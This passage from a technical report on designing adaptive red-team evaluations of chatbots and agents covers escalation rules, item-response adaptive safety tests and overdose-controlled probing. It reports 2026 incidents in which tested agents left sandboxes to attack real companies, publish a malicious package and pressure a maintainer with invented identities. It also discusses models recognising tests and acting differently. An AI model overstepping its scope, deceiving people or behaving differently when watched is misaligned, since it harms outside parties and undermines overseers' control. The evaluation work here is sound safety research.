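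The hit rates at each level also give 3.5. The chatbot gave in on one of four trials at 8 turns and three of four at 16, and 3.5 is halfway between those levels on the log2 scale.

Ten trials still leave a lot of doubt. Oron's rough benchmark is the precision an experimenter would get by observing n thresholds directly. The variance of the estimated percentile would then be about

p(1 − p) / (n × f²),

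where p is the target hit rate and f is the density of thresholds at the target. If the thresholds follow a normal curve through the two observed hit rates, f is about 0.54 per doubling. Ten directly observed thresholds would then give a 95% range of roughly 8 to 17 turns, and ten yes-or-no results give less information than that.

An evaluator can learn more from a conversation than from an explosion. If the promise comes at turn 11 of 16, the evaluator knows that case's exact threshold, and a discovery curve uses this information better than the up-and-down rule does. The rule suits intensities that the evaluator has to set before the probe begins, such as the strength of the attacker model, or a turn limit around which the tester plans the whole conversation. The rule also produces a hit about half the time. This is harmless on a test copy of the chatbot, but where a hit can cause harm,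 the evaluator needs a limit on escalation like those in drug trials.

### Rules that target other percentiles

To find the intensity at which 10% of cases fail, the evaluator has to go up less readily than down. Christensen and Novik (2026), in *Stop using limiting stimuli as a measure of sensitivities of energetic materials*, recommend the *biased-coin design*, which Durham and Flournoy published in 1993. For a target hit rate p below one half, the evaluator goes down after every hit. After a miss, the evaluator goes up with probability p/(1 − p) and otherwise stays at the same level. For p = 10%, that probability is 1 in 9. The level settles where moves down and moves up are equally frequent:

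F(x) = (1 − F(x)) × p/(1 − p).

This equation holds exactly when F(x) = p. Christensen and Novik's description mistakenly swaps the two directions, so anyone who followed it literally would raise the intensity after every hit.

A version without a coin raises the intensity only after k misses in a row at one level, and lowers it after any hit. The two moves are equally likely where (1 − F(x))^k = 1/2, so requiring three misses in a row targets a hit rate of about 21%. Oron found that this design converged faster and estimated more precisely than other designs aimed at the same percentiles.

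The *Robbins–Monro procedure* of 1951 replaces the fixed ladder with steps that shrink:

log xᵢ₊₁ = log xᵢ − aᵢ(yᵢ − p),

where yᵢ is again 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, and aᵢ sets the size of step i. The steps must add up to infinity, so that the level can reach the target from any starting point, while their squares must have a finite sum, so that chance results eventually stop moving it. Steps of the form c/i satisfy both conditions. With p = 50% and aᵢ = 2/i on the log2 scale, a miss at 8 turns raises the limit by a full doubling to 16, and a hit there lowers it by half a doubling to about 11. The next level due is itself the estimate, and the evaluator doesn't have to assume any shape for F.

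The procedure works less well for targets far from the median. With p = 1%, a hit lowers the level 99 times as far as a miss raises it at the same step size. After an unlucky early hit, the steps may shrink too quickly for the level to recover in any realistic number of trials. In 2004 Joseph published a modified version that replaces p with a changing sequence and works better for percentiles such as 10% and 90%.

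The *Langlie procedure*, from 1962, needs a lower and an upper bound. With bounds of 4 and 64 turns, the first trial is halfway between them on the log scale, at 16. The evaluator then moves halfway to the lower bound after a hit and halfway to the upper bound after a miss, so two hits at the start lead to 8 and then to about 6. The exception is when a stretch of the most recent results contains as many hits as misses. The next level is then halfway between the current level and the level where that stretch began. The trials soon cluster around the median. The U.S. Department of Defense recognises the procedure for testing single-use devices, but only for estimating the median.

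*Revisiting the Langlie procedure* (Christensen, 2024) proves that these levels never settle on one value. However long the test runs, the surplus of hits or misses occasionally reaches a new value, and the next level then jumps halfway to one of the bounds. The evaluator therefore cannot use the last level as the estimate and has to fit a curve to all the results instead. That estimate may be biased if the curve has the wrong shape.

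A Bayesian evaluator starts with probabilities for where the threshold lies and tests at the level expected to give the most information about it. Suppose the chatbot's typical threshold is equally likely to be 4, 8, 16 or 32 turns, and a trial produces a hit 90% of the time at or above the threshold and 10% of the time below it. The most informative trial is the one whose outcome is hardest to predict. That trial is at 8 turns, where the chance of a hit is 50%. After a miss, the probabilities for the four thresholds become 5%, 5%, 45% and 45%. The most informative next level is then 16, and a hit there raises the probability of 16 to 75%.

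Drug researchers often use a different Bayesian rule, the *continual reassessment method*. It updates the curve after each group of patients and gives the next group the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the target. Both rules use all the earlier results, while the up-and-down rule uses only the last one. But Oron showed that continual reassessment is very sensitive to a run of unusual patients early in a trial, so two trials under identical conditions can go very differently. The method also isn't certain to converge on the right dose. He proposed a hybrid that follows the up-and-down rule unless the evidence for overriding it is strong, and in his simulations the hybrid was more robust than continual reassessment.

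Christensen and Novik compared three of the rules on simulated materials with six different response curves, targeting hit rates from 10% to 90%. The biased-coin design and Joseph's version of Robbins–Monro estimated the targets about equally well, and both did better than the up-and-down rule with a fitted normal curve. None of the three gave trustworthy confidence intervals after 30 trials, so Christensen and Novik recommend about 100. They favour the biased coin when the shape of the curve is unknown. Their comparison makes it look somewhat better than it is, because they started every biased-coin and up-and-down run exactly at the target percentile.

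Oron, Christensen, Christensen and Novik all worked with materials, patients or simulated data. None of them tried these rules on an AI system, so the error rates they report may not hold for a chatbot.

### Failures that occur once in a hundred cases

The insurer probably cares less about the median than about the turn limit at which 1% of conversations produce a promise. An up-and-down campaign provides almost no information about that limit, because nearly all its trials take place at turn limits where about half the conversations fail. The evaluator has to extrapolate from the middle of the curve to its tail, so the estimate depends on the shape assumed for the curve.

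The ten trials above illustrate the problem. Three standard curves pass through the observed hit rates of 25% at 8 turns and 75% at 16, but they give very different predictions for short conversations:

| Assumed shape (log2 scale) | Hit rate at 4 turns | Hit rate at 1 turn | Limit with a 1% hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.2% | 0.0001% | 3.4 turns |
| Logistic | 3.6% | 0.05% | 2.7 turns |
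| Cauchy | 10.2% | 4.5% | None, since 1 turn already exceeds it |

More trials around 11 turns would pin down the median without showing which row is right.

Broniatowski and Miranda (2021), in *A sequential design for extreme quantiles estimation under binary sampling*, measured how large the errors can be. They tried to estimate the stress at which one aircraft-engine part in a thousand fails. They simulated up-and-down campaigns of 100 trials, then extrapolated using the correct shape of the curve. Under one model, the estimated stress was 40% off on average. Under a normal curve with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, the error was about 180%. The true stress in that case is about 29, so an error of that size puts the average estimate below zero, which is physically meaningless. The estimates of the mean were within 6%, but the estimates of the spread were much too high, and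 the spread matters far more in the tail. Continual reassessment with 500 trials also did poorly, because almost nothing fails near the target.

A biased-coin rule can target a 1% hit rate directly by giving the intensity a 1 in 99 chance of going up after each miss. But even if the evaluator starts at the right intensity, 100 trials there produce one hit on average, so a useful estimate takes several hundred trials.

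Broniatowski and Miranda's remedy is *splitting*, which breaks a small probability into a product of larger ones. If 20% of parts fail at stress s₁, 20% of those weak parts would also fail at a lower stress s₂, and 25% of the parts that fail at s₂ would also fail at s₃, then the failure rate at s₃ is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 1%.

Each stage has plenty of failures to count, but weak parts are hard to obtain because a test destroys the ones it identifies. Broniatowski and Miranda propose making specimens with internal spherical flaws up to 1.8 mm across, assuming that a flawed specimen behaves like a naturally weak one. Their simulations still had large errors. With an improved curve-fitting method, the average error was between 22% and 50% depending on the model, and single runs varied much more.

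They did not apply splitting to AI systems, but a chatbot has one advantage over an engine part: the evaluator can reset it and test the same case again. Suppose an evaluator runs 600 cases with a limit of 16 turns, and 120 produce a hit. The evaluator reruns those 120 at a lower limit and gets 24 hits, then reruns the 24 at a still lower limit and gets 6. So 1% of the original cases produced a hit at all three limits, and finding them took 744 trials instead of the 1,800 needed to run every case at every limit.

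This reduces the number of trials but not the number of cases, and the final figure is still based on six hits. It also errs on the optimistic side if chance affects the outcome, because a case that would have failed at the lowest limit may survive an earlier round by chance, and the evaluator then never tests it again.

### Limiting stimuli and "broken within N attempts"

Many safety tests report the lowest level that produced any response, rather than a percentile. The United Nations' recommended friction test for explosives starts at a high load and moves down after each explosion. It ends at the first load that causes no explosion in six trials in a row. The lowest load that caused an explosion is the material's *limiting stimulus*, and the UN manual classes the material as sensitive if this load is below 80 newtons.

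Christensen and Novik argue that this number changes with the details of the test, so it isn't a property of the material. The manual allows intermediate loads "if necessary" without defining when they are necessary. In 100,000 simulated tests of the same material, the verdict was "sensitive" 76.6% of the time with the standard loads and 87.6% of the time with all the intermediate loads. The rates differ because the next standard load below 80 newtons is 60, so the material has to explode at 60 to count as sensitive. With the intermediate loads, an explosion at 72 is enough.

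They found the same problem in laboratory tests of PETN, a common explosive. A test with the standard loads gave a limiting load of 80 newtons, which classed the material as insensitive, but a test with the intermediate loads gave 48 newtons, which classed it as sensitive. In the simulations, the test with intermediate loads also took 37 trials on average, more than the 30 in NATO's up-and-down procedure, which does estimate a well-defined quantity.

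The objection applies only partly to claims that an AI system was "broken within N attempts". If the evaluator fixes the attack, the set of cases and N in advance, the share of cases broken within N attempts is a well-defined quantity with a standard error. This share changes with N, but readers of the report can see what N was.

The objection applies fully to a claim such as "the weakest attacker that broke the system within N attempts". This result depends on which attackers the evaluator had prepared, which level the evaluator started at and how many attempts each attacker got. A level with an 11% hit rate needs 6 attempts for an even chance of at least one hit, and a level with a 2.7% hit rate needs 25. Giving each level more attempts therefore tends to make the "weakest successful attacker" weaker, even though the system is the same.

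Christensen and Novik also list several studies that misread the six-trial test as finding the level with a one-in-six chance of explosion. An AI evaluator could easily make a similar mistake and conclude that a chatbot that resisted 100 attempts fails less than 1% of the time. By Kaur's calculation, that conclusion requires 299 prompts without a hit, even allowing a 5% risk of error. Evaluators can avoid most of these mistakes by reporting the number of trials and hits at every level, because readers can then estimate whichever percentile they need.

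### Escalation from light to heavy probes

Red-teamers of AI agents already choose the next intensity from the last result, though usually with a simpler rule. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source testing tool from Tencent. The tool first checks what the agent can do. If the agent lacks the ability that an attack would exploit, the tool sends at most one light probe and moves on. Otherwise it starts with direct, harmless-looking requests. It escalates only if the agent refuses, first to disguised requests and then to open jailbreak attempts. It stops testing for a type of weakness once it confirms one instance, and reports how many exchanges the testing took in total.

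The order makes sense when a heavy probe costs much more than a light one. Suppose that a light probe takes one exchange and a heavy one takes twenty, and that the heavy probe succeeds wherever the light one would. Going straight to the heavy probe always costs twenty exchanges. Starting with the light one costs

1 + (1 − p) × 20,

where p is the light probe's chance of success. This is cheaper whenever p is above 5%, and at p = 30% it takes 15 exchanges on average. Against a well-defended agent that refuses nearly every light probe, the first steps are a small waste. Yang and colleagues describe this schedule without comparing it with any other, so its actual savings are unknown.

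This kind of escalation is good for finding a weakness but poor for measuring how hard it is to exploit, because it never goes back down after a hit. The lightest successful probe is also a limiting stimulus, with all the faults of one. If three levels have hit rates of 10%, 30% and 60% on fresh cases, the first hit comes at the light level in 10% of campaigns, at the middle level in 27% and at the heavy level in 38%, and the other 25% find nothing. One evaluator could therefore honestly report that an agent is easy to break while another honestly reports that the same agent is secure.

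An evaluator who needs a measurement can continue from the first hit with an up-and-down or biased-coin campaign, since the escalation has found a sensible level to start from. A stopping rule determines how long the campaign runs.

### Adaptive tests with fixed prompts

The best-tested adaptive schedules for AI models come from *item response theory*, a statistical method from educational testing. It places models and test prompts on a common scale. The chance that a model responds safely to a prompt is

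P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's safety level, b is the prompt's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. A model has an even chance on a prompt whose difficulty equals its safety level. Researchers first estimate a and b for every prompt from the responses of many models. A new model then takes an adaptive test:

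1. Start with an average value for θ.
2. Choose the unused prompt with the most *information*, which is a² × P × (1 − P) at the current θ.
3. Record whether the response is safe, and update θ.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

A safe response raises the estimate of θ and usually leads to a harder prompt, while an unsafe one leads to an easier prompt. Suppose all prompts have a = 2. A prompt that the model has an even chance of handling safely provides information of 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. A prompt that it handles safely 99% of the time provides only 0.04, so it takes 25 such prompts to learn as much as from one well-matched prompt. The standard error of the estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information, or about 0.32 after ten well-matched prompts.

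Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tried this on six safety benchmarks. They repeatedly set ten models aside, estimated the prompt parameters from the others, and checked whether a short adaptive test ranked the ten in the same order as the full benchmark. Wherever a rank correlation above 0.90 was attainable, the adaptive test reached it with at least 80% fewer responses. On AIR-Bench 2024, it used 99.9% fewer, or about six of the 5,694 prompts.

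Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found something similar with eight benchmarks and 192 models. About ten adaptively chosen prompts were enough to recover the full-benchmark score on several of them, a saving of 97% to 99%.

Most of these savings seem to come from dropping prompts on which almost all models behave alike, rather than from adapting to the individual model. When Spagliardi and colleagues gave every model the same fixed subset of informative prompts, they still saved between 80% and 99.8%, nearly the same range as with adaptive selection. An evaluator who has to compare models might therefore prefer the fixed subset.

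A short test also has the faults of the long one. If the benchmark has no prompts about flood damage, the ten prompts drawn from it won't cover flood damage either. The information rule, like the up-and-down rule, tends to select trials with an even chance of a hit, so it places a model on a scale but provides little information about failures that occur once in a thousand conversations.

Safety also varies along more than one dimension. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single factor explained 47% of the variation between models, while three explained 77%. They interpret the three as strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and behaviour on requests whose harm depends on context. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on a benchmark that checks whether they answer harmless requests (correlation about −0.7). A combined adaptive test would mix these qualities into a score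 that is hard to interpret, so it is better to test each one separately.

Neither group varied the intensity of its probes, because every prompt in these benchmarks is fixed. Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter proposes using the same method with attacks of different strengths, choosing a stronger attack when the model resists and a weaker one when it doesn't. The chapter says this should need a third to a half as many attacks as a fixed test. That figure comes from ordinary adaptive testing, where the test-takers are not under attack, and the chapter supports the idea with simulated models rather than real ones.

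### When the assumptions fail

All these rules assume that a more intense probe is more likely to succeed. The evidence on conversations is mixed, as the hardening and wearing-down experiments suggest. If the assumption fails, an up-and-down campaign can give a badly misleading result. Suppose an attack on a chatbot succeeds 30% of the time at 8 turns, 40% at 16, 25% at 32 and 10% at 64, perhaps because the tester's plan for a long conversation makes the attack easier to recognize. The success rate never reaches 50%, so the level climbs to the top of the ladder and mostly stays there. The evaluator then reports that breaking the chatbot takes more than 64 turns, even though 16 turns are enough 40% of the time.

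To guard against this, the evaluator can run every fifth trial at a level drawn at random from the whole ladder and ignore its result when choosing the next level in the up-and-down sequence. Ten such trials in a campaign of fifty won't measure the curve accurately, but if moderate probes work and the longest ones don't, they have a fair chance of revealing it.

The rules also assume that one trial doesn't affect the next. A chatbot that retains the last conversation may respond more cautiously in this one, and an agent may be working with files that an earlier probe changed. The evaluator should therefore start each trial in a new conversation, with the memory cleared and the agent's environment restored. Resets don't help when a human tester gets better during the campaign, which lowers the estimated threshold even though the chatbot stays the same. Spreading the intensity levels at random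 over early and late trials makes this drift easier to spot.

Using fresh cases also changes what the evaluator measures. An evaluator who keeps testing one dental claim learns how many turns that claim takes, just as a perception experiment finds one person's threshold by raising and lowering the stimulus. An evaluator who draws a new claim each time learns the median across claims, much as a drug trial finds a percentile of the population by giving each dose to new patients. Both results are useful, but a sequence that mixes new and repeated cases measures neither the one claim nor the median across claims.

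Finally, the system has to stay the same throughout testing. A provider may replace the model behind an interface without notice, and a model may behave differently once it recognises a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested checks for both problems. To detect a replaced model, the evaluator gives the system a 40-prompt test and compares the result with the claimed model's earlier safety level. This catches a swap only if the two models differ enough in safety.

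Evaluators can check whether a model behaves differently under test by looking for unlikely patterns, such as failing easy prompts while passing hard ones. Researchers tried such a check on models instructed to act with extra caution on only some of the prompts. It caught at least 80% of these cases, at a setting that also flagged 10% of the ordinary models, but it used 196 prompts. A ten-prompt adaptive test leaves out most of the easy and hard prompts that would reveal such a pattern, so an evaluator who suspects that a model recognises the test should add some of them back.

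## When a stronger probe carries its own risk

Under the up-and-down rule, the evaluator raises the intensity after every miss, up to the top of the ladder. Two problems can force the evaluator to set that top below the strongest probe available. A strong probe can do harm outside the test, for instance when an agent with a day to work and an internet connection breaks into a stranger's server. It can also look so unlike ordinary use that the model recognises the test and behaves differently. In 2026, evaluators documented several cases of harm outside the test. There is plenty of evidence that models recognise tests, but very little that stronger probes make recognition more likely.

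### Test runs that reached real systems

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which its model Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of those runs, across three incidents, Claude got into the real systems of three organisations.

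All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises in environments built by Irregular, in which a model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 found and attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

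Anthropic later revised both the count and the explanation. Transcripts missed in its first search contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, bringing the total to seven runs. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude kept describing the internet as simulated in its written reasoning. In its later assessment, Anthropic also blamed the models for interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and for being willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. When separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown each tool output in isolation, they judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said the system was real at only 1% of its actions.

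The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and the worst harm came late in at least two of them. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions on the intended target before it found the real company. Mythos 5 reached the internet at about action 30 but didn't publish its package until about action 1,400. A limit of 1,000 actions would have ended both runs before the worst harm, although Mythos 5 would still have spent nearly all of its run on the open internet.

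AISI, by contrast, had opened the internet on purpose. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a late-July comparison of two simulated networks, with seven models and 122 runs. The developers' misuse filters were off so that AISI could measure the models' full capabilities. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

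The 19 actions are far from independent, because most belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. Later agents also found and used accounts that an earlier one had left online. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task by permitted means. AISI thinks this made overstepping more likely, though some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed. An evaluator can check beforehand that the task has a solution, which removes this source of risk without weakening the test.

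### Pauses and new safeguards

Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. It also stopped related evaluations and disabled internal access to the most capable models. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, reports that both internal and external cyber evaluations had resumed. Anthropic had also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by August 31, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or a better monitor.

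Anthropic's main new safeguard is a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks outside evaluators who test its models with reduced safeguards to follow these rules:

- Run cyber evaluations in a sealed sandbox (an isolated computing environment) whose only outside connection is to the model itself, and verify the seal before every evaluation.
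- Set the model to look for a way out of the sandbox beforehand, under close human supervision.
- Confirm that the task has a solution.
- State in the prompt what is in scope, and give boundaries as instructions rather than as claims about the environment.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout, and end any run that leaves its scope.

The rule about instructions addresses a fault in the July incidents, where Claude was told it had no internet access. This false claim gave it a reason to treat real systems as fake. An instruction not to use the internet still applies if somebody leaves the connection open. Where an evaluation needs the internet, Anthropic will first determine with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its scope. AISI is adding finer network controls and live monitoring, and its evaluators now have to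 justify internet access each time.

Stating the scope only at the start of a long run may not be enough to keep a model within it. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 transcript from points near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder of what was in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it took three turns in between. Evaluators who lengthen a probe should therefore repeat the limits during the run.

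### Escalation with overdose control

The first trials of a cancer drug raise a similar problem, because doctors want to find the highest dose that patients can tolerate without giving many patients more than that. Continual reassessment doesn't guard against overdosing, because it treats a dose that is slightly too risky the same as one that is slightly too safe. Babb, Rogatko and Zacks proposed escalation with overdose control in *Cancer phase I clinical trials* (1998). Their method explicitly limits the chance of giving a patient too high a dose.

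H(x) is the probability that a probe of intensity x causes harm. It differs from F(x), the probability of a hit, because a probe can find the failure without harming anyone and can do harm without finding it. The highest probability of harm that the evaluator will tolerate is h, and α is the highest acceptable chance that a level's probability of harm exceeds h.

1. Choose h and α, and give each plausible harm curve a starting probability.
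2. Run a probe or a small batch at the lowest level, and record any harm.
3. Update the probability of each curve in the light of the results.
4. For each level x, add up the probabilities of all the curves on which H(x) is above h. The sum is the chance that this level is too high.
5. Use the highest level whose sum is no more than α for the next probe or batch.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the budget runs out.

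In symbols, the next level is the highest x for which

P(H(x) > h, given the results so far) ≤ α.

A common choice for α is 25%, which means treating an overshoot as three times as bad as a shortfall of the same size.

Suppose an evaluator can let an agent work for 2, 4, 8 or 16 hours. The evaluator counts any attempt to act outside the permitted scope as harm, even if the sandbox stops it, and tolerates such attempts in up to 10% of runs. (The curves, starting probabilities and results are all invented.)

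| Possible curve | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| B | 2% | 5% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| C | 1% | 2% | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| D | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |

Four hours is too long only if curve A is right, and curve A has a starting probability of 40%. That is above the 25% limit, so the evaluator starts at 2 hours and updates after every ten runs. If curve A were right, the probability that twenty runs at 2 hours would all be harmless is 0.95^20, or 36%. If curve D were right, it would be 90%. Twenty harmless runs therefore reduce curve A's probability to 24%, which is below the limit, so the evaluator can move up to 4 hours.

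| Results so far | Chance that 4 hours is too long | Chance that 8 hours is too long | Chance that 16 hours is too long | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 70% | 90% | 2 hours |
| 20 harmless runs at 2 hours | 24% | 57% | 85% | 4 hours |
| 30 more harmless runs at 4 hours | 0.1% | 22% | 66% | 8 hours |
| 10 more runs at 8 hours, 2 of them harmful | 0.1% | 63% | 95% | 4 hours |

Because two runs were harmful, the evaluator goes back to 4 hours. If only one had been harmful, the chance that 8 hours is too long would have been 23%, and the evaluator would have stayed at 8 hours.

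The example works because harm is common enough to show up within a few dozen runs. Real harm from an evaluation is usually much rarer, so the evaluator knows little about the harm curve. Anthropic's first count was one run in 23,500, while AISI's was one in 12. The two reviews differed in tasks, models and internet access, so neither rate is a safe starting point for another evaluator. If the evaluator must distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000, twenty harmless runs shift the odds by less than 2%, so the cap depends almost entirely on the starting probabilities.

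Overdose control also requires the result of one probe before the next begins, but an incident can go undetected for months. Anthropic found the January incident in August, and the two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. The calculation above assumes that runs are independent, which is false when one agent picks up accounts that another has left behind.

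Evaluators can partly compensate for the rarity of harm by counting near misses, such as the actions that the monitor blocks in the example. Near misses occur more often than damage, and evaluators see them immediately. But this method assumes that damage becomes more likely as near misses become more likely, and nobody has established this for AI agents.

### How often models recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers measure it by asking the model, reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, or looking for signs of it in the model's internal activity.

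In 2025, Needham and colleagues tested directly whether models can tell tests from real use. According to The Decoder, they used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, divided equally among chatbot tests, real chats, agent tests and real agent tasks. Leading models did well, but all of them labelled more transcripts as tests than there were, so a model that calls something a test may not have recognised one.

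How often models mention a test in their reasoning depends heavily on the model and the type of test. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found such remarks in 12.6% to 51.8% of responses when they gave open reasoning models sets of harmful requests and tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. The average was 2.7% when a cue about a preferred answer was in the user's message and 0.9% when it was in a tool's output.

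Training can also make a model more aware that it is being tested. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI reports that during a stage of o3's training meant to improve capabilities, the share of alignment tests in which the model remarked on being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on capability tests.

Counting remarks misses any awareness that a model doesn't put into words. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of contrasting prompts to derive a direction in each model's internal activity that runs from "real user" to "evaluator". At each model's best layer, this direction separated real user messages from prompts in an honesty test with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.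 Yet at least 93.9% of each model's 3,000 responses to the honesty test contained no sign of awareness, and the internal measure hardly predicted which ones did. Real messages also differ from test prompts in topic and style, so some of the separation may reflect those differences.

The results of Feng, Minegishi and colleagues suggest that discarding every response that mentions a test would not be enough to solve the problem. They held 5,000 of a model's artificial neurons at their ordinary level of activity, which reduced remarks about testing to at most 1.4% of responses. In QwQ-32B, the model they studied in most detail, refusals of harmful requests also fell, even in responses that had never mentioned a test. The remarks themselves accounted for only 4% to 10% of this fall. About half of it arose because the same neurons also contribute directly to refusing, so lower awareness does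 not explain all of it.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can bias a result in either direction. A model that refuses more often during a test looks safer than it is. In a hacking exercise, a model that thinks everything is simulated may act more recklessly than it would elsewhere. When Anthropic recreated parts of its incidents in simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5. In all the harmful runs, the model had treated the situation as fake in some way. Since the situation was fake, Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world.

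### Whether heavier probes give the test away

None of these studies measured awareness at increasing levels of probe intensity while keeping everything else the same, so the evidence for a cap on these grounds is indirect.

One example is the hardening that Owiredu-Ashley observed in long conversations. It is consistent with a model detecting that the user has bad intentions, but he could not determine the cause from his data. Detecting an attacker is also different from detecting a test, because a model that refuses a persistent attacker in deployment is doing what its developer wants.

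OpenAI's results give some reason to doubt that longer reasoning alone makes a model more aware of being evaluated. OpenAI tracked how often o3 reasoned about graders, monitors or rewards that the scenario had not mentioned. In a test about falsifying records, this became more common during training while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant. In another test, the model learned either that a high score would block its deployment or that a low score would. Reasoning about being evaluated increased during training only when a high score would block deployment. The consequences described in a prompt may therefore matter more than its length, but OpenAI compared stages of training rather than lighter and heavier probes.

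The Mythos 5 incident shows that a model's answers about its situation can change a great deal during one run. Anthropic paused copies of the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. That figure later fell to almost zero, then recovered to about 30% after the system condensed the long transcript a second time. The incident is weak evidence about how the length of a run affects recognition of real tests, because it was a single run in which the model increasingly believed, wrongly, that it was in a simulation.

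Evaluators could use the same technique to measure the effect directly by running the same tasks at several intensities. At fixed points, they could copy each transcript and ask in the copy whether the model thinks it is in a test, leaving the original run undisturbed. The wording of the question would have to stay the same, because Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when the question came as a private note, against 13% otherwise. Until somebody runs such an experiment, evaluators have more reason to make heavy probes realistic than to avoid them.

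### The case for pushing harder

A cap leaves every failure above it untested, and real attackers don't have to observe it. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) describes attacks of up to five rounds, whose success rate against nearly every model rose steadily from the second round to the fifth. Successful attacks also became more harmful. The extra rounds made the most difference for models that had looked fairly robust early on, so a two-round cap would have been most misleading about those models.

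The 2026 incidents are also a reason to use heavy probes. Anthropic's pre-release testing had not shown that Mythos 5 would behave so badly, and AISI had not expected such severe deception. Both learned of these failures because agents had worked for a long time on hard tasks with an open connection. A schedule limited to short runs would probably have missed the failures, which might then have been discovered in ordinary use.

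Better containment lets an evaluator keep much of that benefit at a lower risk. The chance that a run causes outside harm is the chance that the agent oversteps multiplied by the chance that containment fails to stop it. Suppose an agent oversteps in one run in 12, as in AISI's evaluation, and containment stops 99 of every 100 attempts. Harm then occurs in about one run in 1,200, so an evaluator who tolerates harm in one run in 1,000 can keep the same intensity.

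Containment can delay testing. In August 2026, OpenAI required its strictest security safeguards for all work involving its Astra models, and a significant number of training and evaluation jobs stayed paused until it could move them to environments that met the standard. OpenAI moved safety work first. A similar delay could use up the entire testing period of an outside evaluator with four days of access.

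Sealing the environment to raise the cap on harm may also increase the risk of evaluation awareness, because an agent may more easily recognise a test that lacks the live websites and other people it would meet in real work. One compromise is to run the heaviest probes in a sealed sandbox and lighter, more realistic ones with a closely monitored internet connection, and to report the two sets of results separately.

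## Dividing a fixed budget among probes

An evaluator who has capped the intensity still has to divide the budget. The same money might pay for thirty short conversations with the insurer's chatbot or six long ones, and the conversations could all be about dental claims or cover all ten kinds of claim.

### Many light probes or a few heavy ones

Suppose that every probe has the same target, that the probes are independent and that the evaluator knows the response curve F(x). The campaign finds nothing only if every probe misses, so the chance of that is the product of the terms 1 − F(xᵢ). Logarithms turn this product into a sum. Define

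H(x) = −ln(1 − F(x)),

which statisticians call the *cumulative hazard*. (H stood for the probability of harm in the method for overdose control. From here on it means the cumulative hazard.) The chance of missing everything is then

e^(−(H(x₁) + … + H(xₙ))),

so the evaluator wants the largest total hazard that the budget can buy. If all probes have intensity x, the B/c(x) probes in the budget have a total hazard of B × H(x)/c(x). The best intensity is therefore the one with the highest H(x)/c(x). Mixing intensities cannot beat it, because no probe in the mixture buys hazard more cheaply, although a lighter probe can use up money that would otherwise be left over.

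Let H(x) = 0.05√x, and let a probe cost c(x) = 4 + x, where the 4 pays for setting up the probe and checking its result. The budget is 240. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Intensity | Cost per probe | Number of probes | Chance of a hit per probe | Chance that all probes miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 48 | 4.9% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 6 | 40 | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 8 | 30 | 9.5% | 5.0% |
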